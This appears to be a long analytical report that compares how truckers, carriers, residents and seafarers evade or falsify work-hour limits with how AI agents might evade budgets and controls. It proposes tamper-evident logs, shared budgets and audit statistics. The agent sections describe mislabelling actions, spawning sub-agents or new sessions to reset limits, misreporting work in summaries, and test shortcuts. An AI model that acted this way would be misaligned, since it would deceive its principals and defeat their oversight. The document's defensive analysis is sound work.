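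Kudo and Belzer analysed data on 715 employed drivers from the same survey. Drivers worked fewer total hours if they received some pay for non-driving work. The researchers suggest that drivers work until they reach a target income, which takes less time when more of their work is paid. The survey covered only one point in time, and companies that pay for waiting may also schedule their drivers better, so pay may explain only part of the difference.

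A different approach is to reduce what drivers lose by logging honestly. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) presents the planned trial of a pause in the 14-hour window as a way to give drivers more control over their schedules, but it might also have this effect. A driver stuck at a warehouse could stop the clock openly and would then have less reason to use personal conveyance later to make up the time. The trial would not help with unpaid unloading, because the driver would still lose weekly hours by recording it.

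### Categories for agents

An agent can also mislabel an action. It might describe a permanent deletion as archiving, a real payment as a test, or an outside recipient as a colleague. If the description determines whether an action counts against the budget, harm can accumulate while much of the budget appears unused.

Chen's insurance scheme and Mohammadi's ledger avoid part of this problem because a program outside the model assigns the category. This does not help when a category is free by design. For example, small payments in Chen's scheme can be overused in the same way as personal conveyance.

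Categories exempt from a cap therefore need limits of their own. The architecture firm might exempt returns and exchanges from its spending cap, since they normally cost little, but still limit them to $300 a month. It should also watch their share of all transactions. If exchanges rose from 5 percent of orders to 30 percent after the firm tightened its spending cap, someone should check whether they were really exchanges.

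### Carriers that reopen under a new name

A count can be complete and correctly labelled but still restart at zero if it is tied to a name that is easy to replace. Each US trucking company's safety record is filed under its federal registration number. Some companies that face penalties close down and register under a new number, often with the same people and trucks, and regulators call them chameleon carriers. An inspector who looks up the new number finds no violations.

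The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, developed a way to find them in GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012). Its screen flags a new applicant only if both of these conditions hold:

- **Match:** the registration details match those of an earlier carrier.
- **Motive:** the earlier carrier had a reason to disappear, such as a history of safety violations.

A match alone would flag many honest businesses that had reorganised. With both conditions, the screen flagged 759 new carriers in 2005 and 1,136 in 2010. Of the flagged applicants, 18 percent were involved in severe crashes, compared with 6 percent of other new applicants. A flag is therefore a good reason to investigate, but not enough to refuse registration automatically, because most flagged carriers had no severe crash and GAO did not establish how many were chameleons.

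At the time, FMCSA vetted only bus companies and household movers, which made up 2 percent of new applicants. It adopted GAO's method and extended it to all applicants in February 2016, but the problem has continued. The Miami Herald cites research by the analytics firm Fusable that found reopened carriers are four times as likely as legitimate newcomers to cause severe crashes. In February 2026, a truck crash in Indiana killed four people. The truck belonged to a network of carriers with multiple identities, according to *Congresswoman Hageman Introduces SAFE Act to Combat Chameleon Carriers*, a statement from the office of Congresswoman Harriet Hageman, who sponsored a bill that would require automated screening. By June, the House highway bill also had a provision on chameleon carriers, according to *Lawmakers attempt to show chameleon carriers’ true colors* (2026), also from Hageman's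 office.

Bourque writes in *Perspective*, an industry opinion piece, that FMCSA is also introducing Motus, a registration system that verifies identities. Verification makes it harder to register under a false name, but the agency also has to link real owners to their earlier companies. Some operators do not register again. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that they may take over an existing number instead, so a check on new applicants could miss them.

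A single driver can use the same trick by inventing a co-driver. Two people who share a truck are each allowed 11 hours of driving, so if one person drives under both names, the two logs can show up to 22 hours of lawful driving. Each log looks normal, and to catch this an inspector would have to notice that the second person does not exist.

### New sessions, accounts and sub-agents

Agents can acquire new identities much more easily than trucking companies can. A new session, a second account or a sub-agent may each start with an empty count. If a limit B applies separately to each of k identities and refills over w windows, the total can reach

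k × w × B.

Suppose the purchasing agent can start four sub-agents, and each of the five has its own $500 budget per session. Together they can spend $2,500 in one session and $7,500 in three, although none exceeds its cap.

An agent can't get around its spending limit by creating sub-agents if each sub-agent's budget comes out of its parent's. When an agent with $500 left gives a sub-agent $200, it keeps $300. The sub-agent can divide its $200 further, but the total stays at $500 however many agents share it. When a sub-agent finishes, its parent gets back whatever is unspent. Similarly, when one agent replaces another, the old agent's spending should count against the new agent's limit. Some payment cards already carry past spending over to a replacement card in this way.

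The principal also has to control who can create a new top-level identity. An agent that can open accounts for itself can restart its count by switching to a new one, so opening an account should require someone else's approval.

An agent provider with many customers cannot always tell who is behind a new account. It could adapt GAO's screen by checking whether a new account shares an owner, payment method or credentials with one that it suspended or that ran out of budget. Most matches would probably be harmless. For example, a customer might have reinstalled the software after a crash. The provider could let the customer use the old account's remaining allowance while someone checks, which limits the risk without shutting out honest customers. It should also check accounts that suddenly change hands, because an old account with a clean record may be more useful to an evader than a new one.

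### Residents who under-report their hours

In hospitals and on ships, people whose working hours are limited often record those hours themselves, so they can exceed the limit and leave the excess out of the record.

Estimates of how many medical residents under-report their hours vary widely. In *General surgery residents' views on work hours regulations* (2010), a national survey, 25 percent said they did so, and 16 percent said someone had instructed them to report inaccurately. Only 13 percent of surgical residents responded, so the results may not represent the rest. An essay on KevinMD (2017), a medical website, cites its writers' own study, in which more than 70 percent of residents had exceeded their hours at least once without reporting it. But in *Perceptions of the 2011 ACGME duty hour requirements among residents*, a survey at a single medical centre, 93 percent said their institution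 respected the rules, and only 6 percent said anyone had asked them to break those rules.

Computer records avoid some of the problems of surveys. Dziorny, Orenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Pediatric trainees systematically under-report duty hour violations*, worked out residents' shifts at a children's hospital from the times they used its patient-record system. They compared these with the residents' own reports over 603 four-week periods. In 37 percent of the periods, the computer records showed more violations than the residents had reported, and in 18 percent they showed fewer. Shifts that were too long ran over by a median of 36 minutes. The method can miss work away from a computer, so it probably understates hours. The researchers also left out 168 other periods because the residents had reported no shifts.

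The resident does not always gain from a false report. A programme with too many violations can lose its accreditation, which would harm its residents as well as the hospital. A resident may also feel that staying late for a sick patient matters more than an accurate form. *Resident perspectives on duty hour limits and attributes of their learning environment* found that programmes with good records on hours had enough support staff for residents to finish on time. Where programmes enforced the limits without reducing the workload, residents described the reporting as "dishonest".

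### Seafarers and pressure from employers

*Quantifying an inconvenient truth* (Bhatia, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) analysed 6,304 responses to an online survey of seafarers. On average, respondents worked about 75 hours a week, and 88 percent broke the limits on work and rest at least once a month. When this happened, 64 percent said they sometimes adjusted the record. Another 4 percent answered "other", and most of them said that someone else, such as a superior, adjusted it for them.

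Their main reasons were to avoid findings at inspections (80 percent) and trouble with the company (75 percent). Only 31 percent agreed that money was a reason. About half said they reported violations to their company. Respondents also said what companies do when they receive such a report:

| Company's response | Seafarers who agreed |
|---|---|
| Questions how the ship is managed | 66.7% |
| Expects the ship to adjust the record | 60.1% |
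| Instructs the ship to adjust the record | 49.1% |
| Does not respond | 46.7% |
| Provides more crew | 22.4% |

Respondents volunteered for the survey, and people with grievances may have been more likely to take part, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A charity linked to a transport union paid for the work, though Bhatia and colleagues say the charity did not influence the research. Their general finding is well supported. Accident investigators in several countries have found false rest records, and an older survey of British seafarers found that only 37 percent never under-recorded their hours.

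Better software has not solved the problem. Among seafarers whose ships used recording software, 94 percent said it warned them when the hours exceeded a limit. Bhatia and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such warnings seemed to prompt people to change the entries. Warnings can help a captain plan if they appear before a shift, but after the work is done they may only help people find the entry to change.

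Helen Sampson, who directs a research centre on seafarers, argues in Cardiff University's *Fatigue, anxiety and no access to medical care* that ships can comply with the rules and still leave their crews without enough rest, so even an honest record would not guarantee that a crew is rested.

An agent that summarises its own work can misreport it, as a seafarer can when filling in a rest record. It may omit a failed payment or describe a risky step as routine. Any count should therefore come from the tools that carried out the actions, and the agent's summary should be used only to explain them. The people who run agents may also under-report. If a team loses part of its budget whenever it reports an incident, it has a reason to call the next one a test. The firm will get more honest reports if a team that keeps reaching its limit can get more staff, a smaller workload or a properly reviewed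 increase in the limit.

### Attackers, operators and models

Three different sources can produce the same evasion in an agent, and each calls for its own defence.

| Source | What it may gain | What it may control | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker | money, data or damage | text and files the agent reads, accounts | limits outside the model, shared across identities |
| Operator | more output | sessions, labels, settings | someone else sets the limits and issues identities |
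| Model | a completed task | tool calls, arguments, sub-agents | categories based on effects, tests with binding limits |

An outside attacker can keep trying until something works. If splitting an action into smaller ones fails, the attacker may open more accounts or wait for a risk score to drop. Instructions to the model offer little protection, because the attacker may be able to influence what the model reads. The limit on the total has to hold even if the attacker knows the rule, so keeping one count across all identities is more useful than keeping the threshold secret.

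Operators, the people who run the agent day to day, have legitimate access to the controls, so their evasion can look like ordinary administration. For example, an operator may be able to restart a session count by sending a new identifier. The shipping survey suggests that employers may encourage evasion when the workload does not fit the limits. At the architecture firm, someone who is not judged on the number of completed orders should control the caps, the exempt categories and the creation of new agents.

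A model can also exceed a limit without an attacker or operator encouraging it to. Training often rewards completed tasks, so when a limit blocks the usual route, the model may try another that does not count towards the limit. The model need not intend to deceive anyone, and some of the alternatives may be reasonable.

How often models break their limits depends heavily on the test. In customer-service tests by Kamath and colleagues, unguarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 broke company policy several times as often in airline tasks as in retail ones, and those violations include plain mistakes as well as shortcuts. ImpossibleBench isolates shortcuts better, but its tasks cannot be passed honestly, so its rates are a poor guide to how often models take shortcuts in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists.

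A firm can measure the effect of its own limits by giving an agent the same tasks with and without a cap on tool calls. Suppose it runs 1,000 tasks each way, and the agent starts a sub-agent in 2 percent of tasks without the cap and 9 percent with it. The cap would then account for about seven percentage points. Someone would still have to read a sample of those runs, since delegating can be a sensible way to save tool calls. If the sub-agents mostly repeated calls that the policy engine had just refused, the firm should make them share their parent's count.

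## Records and audits

An auditor can find a split order, a false category or a second account in an accurate log, but not in one that someone has edited to remove the evidence. US regulators tried to prevent such edits when they wrote the rules for electronic logging devices (ELDs) in trucks. The rules are strict, but some companies that sold the devices allegedly helped carriers rewrite their logs.

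### What an ELD records

The specification in the eCFR requires the device to be linked to the truck's engine. The device records when the engine starts and stops, whether the truck is moving, how far it has gone and how long the engine has run. It adds the date, time and position, which neither the driver nor the carrier can adjust. Once the truck passes a set speed of at most 5 miles an hour, the device automatically starts counting driving time.

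A driver can avoid that count by declaring personal use or a move within a yard before setting off, if the carrier has enabled the option. During personal use, the device records position only to a tenth of a degree, or about seven miles north to south, to protect the driver's privacy. This probably makes misuse harder to spot.

The driver enters rest and other work, and the rules on editing depend on the source of each entry:

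| Entry | Source | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Engine starts and stops, logins, device faults | device | nobody |
| Hourly records while the truck is moving | device | nobody |
| Driving time | device | nobody may shorten it, though two drivers sharing a truck can correct a mix-up if both agree |
| Rest and other work | driver | the driver, with a note |

If a driver logs two hours of training as time off, the carrier's staff cannot correct the record themselves. According to FMCSA's *ELD guidance* (2020), they have to wait until the driver submits it and then request a change, which the driver can confirm or reject. If the driver confirms the change, the logging device adds the new version without overwriting the old one. If the driver refuses to certify the record again, the device records that too. The original stays available to the driver for six months because carriers have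 to keep logs for that long (FMCSA, 2017). The explanatory note can be as short as four characters.

If the truck moves while nobody is logged in, the device assigns the driving to an account called "Unidentified Driver", and the carrier has to find the driver or explain the entry. Each driver's account includes a licence number, and a carrier cannot open two accounts for one licence. Drivers who change trucks within a company keep a continuous record, because the device in the latest truck must be able to report on the current day and the previous seven days.

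The regulator also required evidence from outside the device. Carriers had to keep up to eight supporting documents for each day on duty, such as fuel receipts, dispatch records and payroll sheets (FMCSA, 2015). These documents matter most for work other than driving. If a log shows a driver asleep in Indiana at 14:10, a fuel receipt from Ohio with the same time proves something is wrong.

### How carriers and providers falsified logs

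These protections depend on the device's software, and suppliers certify their own devices as meeting the specification. *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System* (Lockridge, 2025) reports that FMCSA had not tested devices or validated their software before listing them as registered.

One kind of fraud requires no change to the software. After a truck hit a bus in 2022, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the carrier, Triton Logistics, had created accounts for drivers who did not exist. The truck driver told investigators that when his hours ran out, he was to stop and call the company's hours-of-service department, whose staff would log him out and log in a new driver so he could keep driving. The ban on two accounts per licence offers little protection when a carrier can enter a licence number for someone who is not in the truck. The NTSB recommended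 that devices produce an audit log showing who changed driver logins, licence numbers and the list of active drivers, and when.

Other frauds involved the providers. Jeremy Disbrow of CVSA, the inspectors' association, said that tampered devices "usually look perfect". He said that in many cases providers also altered shipping papers to match the false logs, so these supporting documents could not serve as a check on the logs. According to a CVSA official quoted by Transport Topics (2026), some devices are designed for manipulation, and providers often change the data during roadside inspections.

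FMCSA announced a new vetting process in December 2025. Its staff now check each applicant's contact details, technical specifications and pictures of the device, and compare the application with lists of current and revoked devices. They can approve the application, ask for more information, investigate further or reject it. The comparison addresses a practice reported by one carrier owner, who told Lockridge that providers whose devices the agency revoked would copy their code and open a new company the following week, much as chameleon carriers do.

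Under the FMCSA's new process, manufacturers of electronic logging devices still certify their own products and the agency still does no laboratory or road tests, as Brandon Wiseman of TruckSafe Consulting pointed out. Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process* therefore overstates the change when it describes it as a replacement for self-certification. The new process can catch an applicant who reuses a revoked device's details, but it is unlikely to reveal that a provider's staff can delete driving time from a server.

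The largest removal so far came on November 12, 2026, when 133 devices left the register. Lockridge (2026), in *133 ELDs Revoked as ATA Pushes Certification Reform*, reports that FMCSA revoked 121 of them and providers withdrew the other 12. The agency alleged three kinds of fraud:

- Carriers could call a support line to erase driving time and create false rest periods while their trucks were on the road.
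- Providers uploaded false logs during roadside inspections.
- Some logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 miles an hour, which made the driving time look shorter.

A 650-mile trip takes ten hours at 65 miles an hour. A log that shows it taking five, at an average of 130 miles an hour, could make the driver appear to have six of the 11 driving hours left. Simply comparing distance with time would catch this, so it is surprising that a provider would risk it. More careful frauds probably avoid such implausible speeds.

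Carriers have 60 days to replace the 121 revoked devices, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026), but the replacements may run the same software. Researchers at the National Motor Freight Traffic Association found that dozens of registered devices may share software platforms under different brand names, according to *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations* by Wilkens (2026), who directs cybersecurity there. If the researchers are right, the 133 removals represent fewer than 133 separate systems, and some of the faulty software is probably still in use.

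The American Trucking Associations (ATA), which represents carriers, wants independent certification of the kind Canada requires. Its November 2026 plan makes six recommendations, and ATA believes FMCSA could carry out three of them fairly quickly without new regulations (Lockridge, 2026, *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification*). An independent tester would probably catch devices that lack required functions. But a provider could submit a compliant version for testing and change the software later, or alter the records on its own servers. ATA's safety policy therefore also supports audits and monitoring after registration, which would matter at least as much as the first test.

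### Tampering and crashes

A CVSA study published in December 2026 links tampering with crashes. It combined US inspection data from International Roadcheck, a three-day campaign in May that targeted ELD tampering, with two years of carriers' crash records and inspection results. *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that carriers cited for tampering had an estimated crash rate 55.7 percent higher than other carriers. Inspectors had also ordered the cited carriers' drivers off the road more often, in 7.31 percent of cases compared with 3.42 percent for other carriers, according to FleetOwner's *CVSA study links ELD tampering to higher crash rates and OOS violations* (2026).

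CVSA warns that these are associations. Tampering can hide long hours, which can cause crashes, but a company that falsifies its logs may also neglect maintenance, hire less experienced drivers or set impossible schedules, and any of these could raise its crash rate. The carriers cited for tampering also had more trucks ordered off the road, which false logs alone would not explain, since they do not cause mechanical defects such as worn brakes. Some of the crashes may also have happened before a carrier began tampering. The difference in drivers ordered off the road may be partly circular, because a false log can itself be grounds for such an order.

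Undetected tampering could bias the comparison in the opposite direction. If skilled tampering produces logs that look perfect, some carriers in the comparison group were also tampering, which could make the two groups look more alike than they are. The study gives inspectors good reason to look closely at a carrier they have caught tampering, but it cannot be used to predict how many crashes accurate logs would prevent.

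### A log the agent cannot change

When an agent keeps its own log, whoever gains from a false record can also produce it, which is roughly the arrangement that failed in trucking. The architecture firm's policy engine already intercepts every order, so it is a natural place to create the log. It should write one entry before a call goes ahead and another when the result comes back. If the second entry is missing, an auditor can tell that something went wrong in between.

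The agent needs no access to where these entries are stored, and the engine needs permission only to add to them. The office manager should not be able to delete them either, since an operator may have more reason than the agent to hide an overspend. If the log stops working, any action with an outside effect should stop too. A carrier has eight days to repair a faulty electronic logging device while its drivers keep paper logs, but an agent could do too much in eight days for anyone to reconstruct from memory.

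Permissions do not protect the log from whoever administers the storage. A hash chain makes changes by that person visible. A hash function turns an entry into a short fingerprint, and each new fingerprint also depends on the previous one. As a toy example, multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the price of the order and keep the last three digits. The purchasing agent's three orders from the 3rd of the month would then produce this chain:

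| Entry | Order | Calculation | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if order 2 becomes $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $180 | 7 × 0 + 180 = 180 | 180 | 180 |
| 2 | $150 | 7 × 180 + 150 = 1,410 | 410 | 310 |
| 3 | $120 | 7 × 410 + 120 = 2,990 | 990 | 290 |

If someone changes the second order to $50 and leaves the fingerprints alone, the calculation no longer gives 410. If they correct that fingerprint, the third one no longer matches. They could recalculate the whole chain, but it would then end in 290, and anyone who had kept the original 990 would know the log had changed.

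A forger could beat the toy rule by also changing the third order to $820, which brings the last fingerprint back to 990. Real systems therefore use functions such as SHA-256, which are designed to make such a substitute infeasible to find. They also hash the whole entry, including the time, the agent's identity, the tool, the arguments and the decision.

The chain is useful only if somebody outside the firm's control, such as its accountant, regularly receives the latest fingerprint and the number of entries. Otherwise, an administrator can rebuild the chain or cut off its last few entries undetected. The ELD specification requires check values for events and files, but a provider that runs the software can presumably recalculate them. If each device had sent a fingerprint to the regulator every hour, a provider could not have erased driving time overnight without creating a mismatch.

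Hash chains cannot detect entries that were false when they were recorded. For example, if a carrier logs in an invented driver, the chain will still be consistent. Hash chains also cannot reveal actions that were never logged.

### Identities and receipts

Each log entry could carry a permanent number for the agent's deployment, along with separate numbers for the session and the copy that acted. An auditor could then add up everything the deployment has done, even across restarts. The firm could also adopt a version of the "Unidentified Driver" account from truckers' electronic logs. Any charge the firm could not trace to an agent would count toward the firm's total until someone explained it, so losing an identity would not free up budget.

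Receipts from the systems that the agent acts on can reveal what the log has missed. The architecture firm could compare its log every night with its suppliers' invoices and its card statement:

| Log | Supplier's record | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| $180 | $180 | nothing |
| $150 | no order | whether the order failed |
| no entry | $120 | how the order bypassed the policy engine |
| $95 | $950 | whether the agent gave a false price |

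The missing entry is the most serious, because it means other orders may have bypassed the engine too. The firm should collect these records directly from the supplier and the card company. If the agent fetched them, it could leave one out or alter it, as ELD providers did with shipping papers. A mail server can confirm that the agent sent a client's file, but some actions, such as reading the file, produce no outside record.

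Someone other than the maker should also test the logger. One simple test is to attempt known actions, including a few that the engine should refuse, and check that every one appears in the log. The firm would need to repeat this after each software update. Using two loggers helps only if they fail for different reasons, and experience with ELDs suggests that two products with different names may run the same code.

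### Logging under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires logging for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The provider, the company that develops the system, must build it to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and check how it operates. Both the provider and the organisation that uses the system must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period.

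These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, for most high-risk uses. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to December 2, 2027, for the uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit. For AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as toys, the new date is August 2, 2028.

An agent that rejects loan applications would be in the high-risk class, but one that buys office supplies almost certainly would not. Even for high-risk systems, the logging articles do not mention hash chains or storage that the agent cannot reach, though the Act's separate cybersecurity rules may require some protection against tampering. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own compliance, as ELD makers do.

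Keeping logs for six months is enough for the truck rules, whose longest count covers eight days, but not for a lifetime limit. If the architecture firm deleted its logs after six months, it could no longer prove how much of the allowance of 50 client documents the agent had used. The firm could delete the contents of the emails and keep the count, the fingerprints and the receipts, so it would not have to store every email for years.

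### What a clean record proves

With complete records, an auditor can determine whether an agent has exceeded a limit. If the mail server shows 43 client documents sent, the agent stayed within its limit of 50. Whether the agent will behave well in future is a statistical question, and a clean record is weaker evidence than many people would expect.

Suppose that an agent takes n actions without a violation, and that each action has the same independent probability p of causing one. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

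(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. If the true rate were above this bound, a record this clean would occur less than 5 percent of the time. That is why statisticians call it a 95 percent upper bound, although it does not mean the rate has a 95 percent chance of being below it.

The last column of this table shows what the bound would allow over a deployment of 10,000 actions:

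| Clean actions in the test | Upper bound per action | Chance of a failure in 10,000 actions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 26% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1% |

An agent can complete 1,000 test actions without a violation and still be almost certain to fail during its deployment. To show that an agent meets the earlier target of one failure in a million actions, the firm needs about three million actions without a violation. At 50 actions a day, the test would last 164 years. A single violation would raise the number of actions needed to about 4.7 million.

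A thousand copies of the agent could finish the test in 60 days, but each would have accumulated only two months of memories and instructions. If risk grows as memory accumulates, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues' experiments suggest, the test would miss the most dangerous period. The copies also share a model and may share its mistakes, so their actions are not independent. When actions within a session tend to fail together, it is better to count sessions than actions. A hundred clean sessions of ten actions each might justify only an upper bound of 3 percent on the failure rate per session, not 0.3 percent per action.

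The firm could test whole lifetimes instead. About 300 complete deployments without a violation would support a 1 percent limit on lifetime risk. This method works even if actions within a deployment depend on each other, as long as the deployments are independent. But it requires just as much testing, because 300 deployments of 10,000 actions each also total three million actions.

These figures also assume that the auditor notices every violation. If an auditor catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. Human testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6 percent. An auditor who did no better would need about 22 million actions with no detected violations to support a one-in-a-million rate.

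A limit that software enforces is much easier to verify. To trust the cap of 50 documents, the firm needs to show that every route to the client files passes through the counter, that two copies of the agent cannot use the same unit of allowance, and that the count survives a restart. Engineers can test these properties directly and prove some of them mathematically. The firm does not need to show that the agent would never try to send a fifty-first document, but the agent's behaviour still matters within the cap, because it might send 50 documents to the wrong people.

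### Sampling, replay and monitoring

Once the agent is in service, the firm can review a random sample of its actions. If 50 of the agent's 10,000 actions were violations, a sample of 300 would have about a 78 percent chance of including at least one. If there were only one violation, the chance would be 3 percent. Random samples are therefore useful for estimating how often ordinary mistakes happen, but they will usually miss a single disaster.

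The auditor should therefore review irreversible actions separately. At Anthropic's estimate of 0.8 percent, the firm would have about 80 of them in 10,000 actions, so checking every one would take less work than reviewing the random sample. The auditor should choose the sample only after the firm has handed over that period's final fingerprint. Otherwise, an operator who learned which sessions the auditor wanted could alter the records of those sessions first.

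Replay uses the log to test a change before it goes live. The simplest kind runs old requests through new rules. If the office manager wants to approve every order above $100, the firm can run last month's orders through that rule and count how many would have needed approval. The rule always gives the same answer for the same order, so the count is exact for those orders. The count does not show how the agent would respond to the new rule, for example by placing smaller orders.

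The firm can also replay a situation to the agent itself. Suppose the agent once paid a forged invoice, and its developers have since changed its instructions. They could present the same invoice 300 times, with recorded replies in place of the real supplier. If the agent refused it every time, and the runs were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate for that invoice would be 1 percent. A random test of normal work might never include a forged invoice, so replay can provide far more evidence about a known danger, though it provides little about new ones. The recordings also become useless once the agent departs from the original run, because nobody knows how the supplier would have replied.

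Continuous monitoring adds evidence from real work. At 50 actions a day, a year without a violation lowers the upper bound on the violation rate to about one in 6,000. If the firm changes the model after 11 months, only the last month's roughly 1,500 actions come from the new version, and on that evidence alone the bound is one in 500. The earlier months may still be relevant if the two models behave alike, but the firm would have to justify that assumption.

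Monitoring can also reveal a change in the violation rate. If an update makes one action in 200 go wrong, the agent will produce a violation about every four days, and a nightly comparison with receipts could catch the first one that leaves a mismatch. An annual audit might find the problem only after 90 violations. Even the nightly check can't stop the first client file from being sent to a stranger, so the firm still needs a limit that blocks the email before it is sent.

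## Enforcement: stops, penalties and exemptions

The earliest way to enforce a limit is to block an action before it happens, such as an email before it is sent. A principal or a regulator can also intervene while the work is under way, at an inspection, or after someone has been harmed.

| When | Trucking | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Before the act | a dispatcher plans a trip that fits the driver's hours, or the driver refuses one that doesn't | a policy engine denies a call |
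| During the work | the driver sees time running out and parks | a monitor narrows the agent's permissions or halts it |
| At inspection | an inspector orders the driver off the road | an auditor finds a mismatch and revokes the agent's access |
| After harm | fines, prosecution, loss of a licence | incident reports, compensation, fines |

Trucking relies heavily on the later enforcement points. An electronic logging device (ELD) records a twelfth hour of driving but doesn't stop the engine, and a truck that shut itself down on a highway would itself be a hazard. An agent's order, by contrast, can simply fail. The later points still matter for agents because a policy engine can only block actions that someone thought to write a rule against.

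### Out-of-service orders

An out-of-service order bars a driver or vehicle from continuing until the problem is fixed. The federal rule, eCFR's *Drivers ordered out of service*, lets FMCSA's agents issue one on the spot to a driver who has exceeded the hours limits or has no log for that day and the previous seven. The carrier may not let that driver back on the road until the hours rules allow it, and it must certify to the agency within 15 days what action it took.

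Inspectors across North America apply criteria that CVSA updates every April. The criteria are meant to find drivers and vehicles that present an "imminent hazard" (CVSA, 2026), so the order is more a safety measure than a punishment.

Since April 1, 2026, the criteria have treated ELD tampering as a separate ground for an out-of-service order when it makes the driver's real hours impossible to determine. Dills (2026), in *ELD-tampering out-of-service orders*, distinguishes this from an ordinary false log. If a driver hides three hours of driving as personal conveyance, the inspector can still work out when the driver drove and rested, and the order lasts until the driver is eligible again. In a case from Oregon, a fuel receipt put the driver in Strafford, Missouri, when the log showed a day off in Arizona, more than 1,000 miles away. Someone had shifted the log by at least three days, and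 the device had kept no trace of the edit, so nobody could tell when the driver had last rested. In such cases the order always lasts ten hours.

That is a sensible way to handle missing evidence, and it would suit agents too. If the architecture firm lost its count of client documents sent, it could treat the allowance of 50 as used up until someone rebuilt the count from the mail server.

A ten-hour stop is a weak deterrent, however. The trade magazine Overdrive reports in *Oregon DOT puts 283 ELD cheats out-of-service* that entirely fabricated logs bring the same stop as many other log violations. The driver in the earlier pay example earned $72 by driving two extra hours. At the same rate, ten hours off the road costs that driver at most $360, so cheating pays unless inspectors catch it at least once every five days. Fines, damage to the carrier's safety record and loss of the device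 would change this calculation. Oregon's inspectors report suspect device models to FMCSA, and such reports have led to revocations.

Nobody necessarily checks that the driver stays put, either. A New Hampshire police lieutenant told Overdrive, for its article *Roadcheck*, that the state documents the order but does not watch the driver afterwards. A driver who leaves early takes a bigger risk, at least under the written rules. FHWA (1994), from the highway agency that then regulated trucks, made a conviction for breaking an order grounds for losing a commercial licence. The original proposal set the loss at between 90 days and five years.

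### What the Roadcheck counts reveal

FleetOwner's *CVSA releases 2026 Roadcheck results highlighting vehicle and driver violations* (2026) gives these totals for the May Roadcheck, which targeted ELD tampering:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| All inspections | 54,575 |
| Inspections that included the driver | 53,271 |
| Drivers ordered off the road | 3,184 |
| Violations: no medical card | 1,072 |
| Violations: hours of service | 929 |
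| Violations: false logs | 266 |
| Violations: ELD tampering | 146 |

The tampering figure works out to one per 365 driver inspections, but this does not mean that one driver in 365 tampers.

The 146 Roadcheck violations may involve fewer than 146 drivers. Arizona recorded 281 tampering violations from 115 inspections in the first seven weeks of the new rule, because its inspectors count each falsified 24-hour period separately, according to Overdrive's *Arizona logs 281 ELD-cheat OOS violations from just 115 driver inspections*. At the same ratio, the Roadcheck violations would represent about 60 drivers.

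Missed cases are a bigger problem. Oregon alone stopped 283 drivers for tampering between April 1 and May 17, nearly twice the Roadcheck total for the whole continent. *How troopers tackle remote ELD manipulation, 'chameleon' operations* (Dills, 2026) reports that roughly half of US states recorded fewer than ten violations in the first two months. Trucks cross state lines all the time, so tampering is unlikely to be that concentrated. Differences in officers' skill at detecting it are a better explanation. Oregon and Arizona both emphasise training, while a New Hampshire sergeant admitted that "we're behind the curve on this".

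The share of inspections that find tampering is roughly the share of inspected drivers who tamper multiplied by the chance of catching them. So 0.27 percent could mean that 0.5 percent tamper and inspectors catch half of them, or that 5.5 percent tamper and inspectors catch one in 20. The campaign's dates are also public, and one inspector suggested to Overdrive that some offenders may have stayed off the road that week. But inspectors do not pick trucks at random, and looking harder at suspicious ones raises the count.

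A rise next year could mean more cheating or better inspectors. The overall figures are no more informative, since inspectors ordered 5.8 percent of drivers off the road in 2026 and 5.9 percent in 2025, according to CVSA's *2025 roadcheck results* (2025).

The architecture firm would have the same trouble interpreting a month with only two blocked orders. Unlike CVSA, it can easily measure its own detection rate by planting violations. If its monitor catches 30 of 60 planted violations, the true number of real violations is probably about twice the number found, as long as the planted ones resemble the real ones.

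### Drivers, carriers and customers

An out-of-service order falls on the driver, who may have had little say in the schedule. The US coercion rule, in force since January 2016, extends responsibility to carriers, shippers, receivers and brokers. FMCSA's *FAQs* (2026) break coercion into three elements:

1. Someone asks a driver to do a job that would break a safety rule.
2. The driver objects that it would.
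3. That person threatens the driver's work or pay, or punishes the driver for refusing.

A threat counts as coercion even if the driver refuses to give in and nothing happens, but the driver must have objected first. In *Prohibiting Coercion of Commercial Motor Vehicle Drivers* (2015), which introduced the rule, FMCSA assured shippers that they did not have to monitor anyone's hours and could not commit coercion until a driver had told them of the problem. The government must prove coercion, though usually only the driver can supply the evidence. The maximum fine at the time was $16,000 per offence.

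The rule has produced few penalties. Drivers had filed 2,636 complaints of coercion or harassment by late October 2019, according to Dills's *Cracks in the system*. About 150 led to fines, and only a handful of those cases cited coercion itself. FMCSA said that intent is hard to prove and that investigators often found other violations they could punish. Some complaints were surely unfounded, so the low rate of fines alone does not show that the rule has failed. But drivers who complain risk their jobs and receive no award if they are right.

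The rule also misses pressure that involves no threat. Overdrive's *Parties other than carriers now subject to enforcement under the coercion rule* describes a fleet owner who told FMCSA about a driver who was nearly out of hours and was detained at a facility for six hours. The owner's staff had arranged safe parking, but it fell through. This would not count as coercion under the rule unless someone also threatened the driver.

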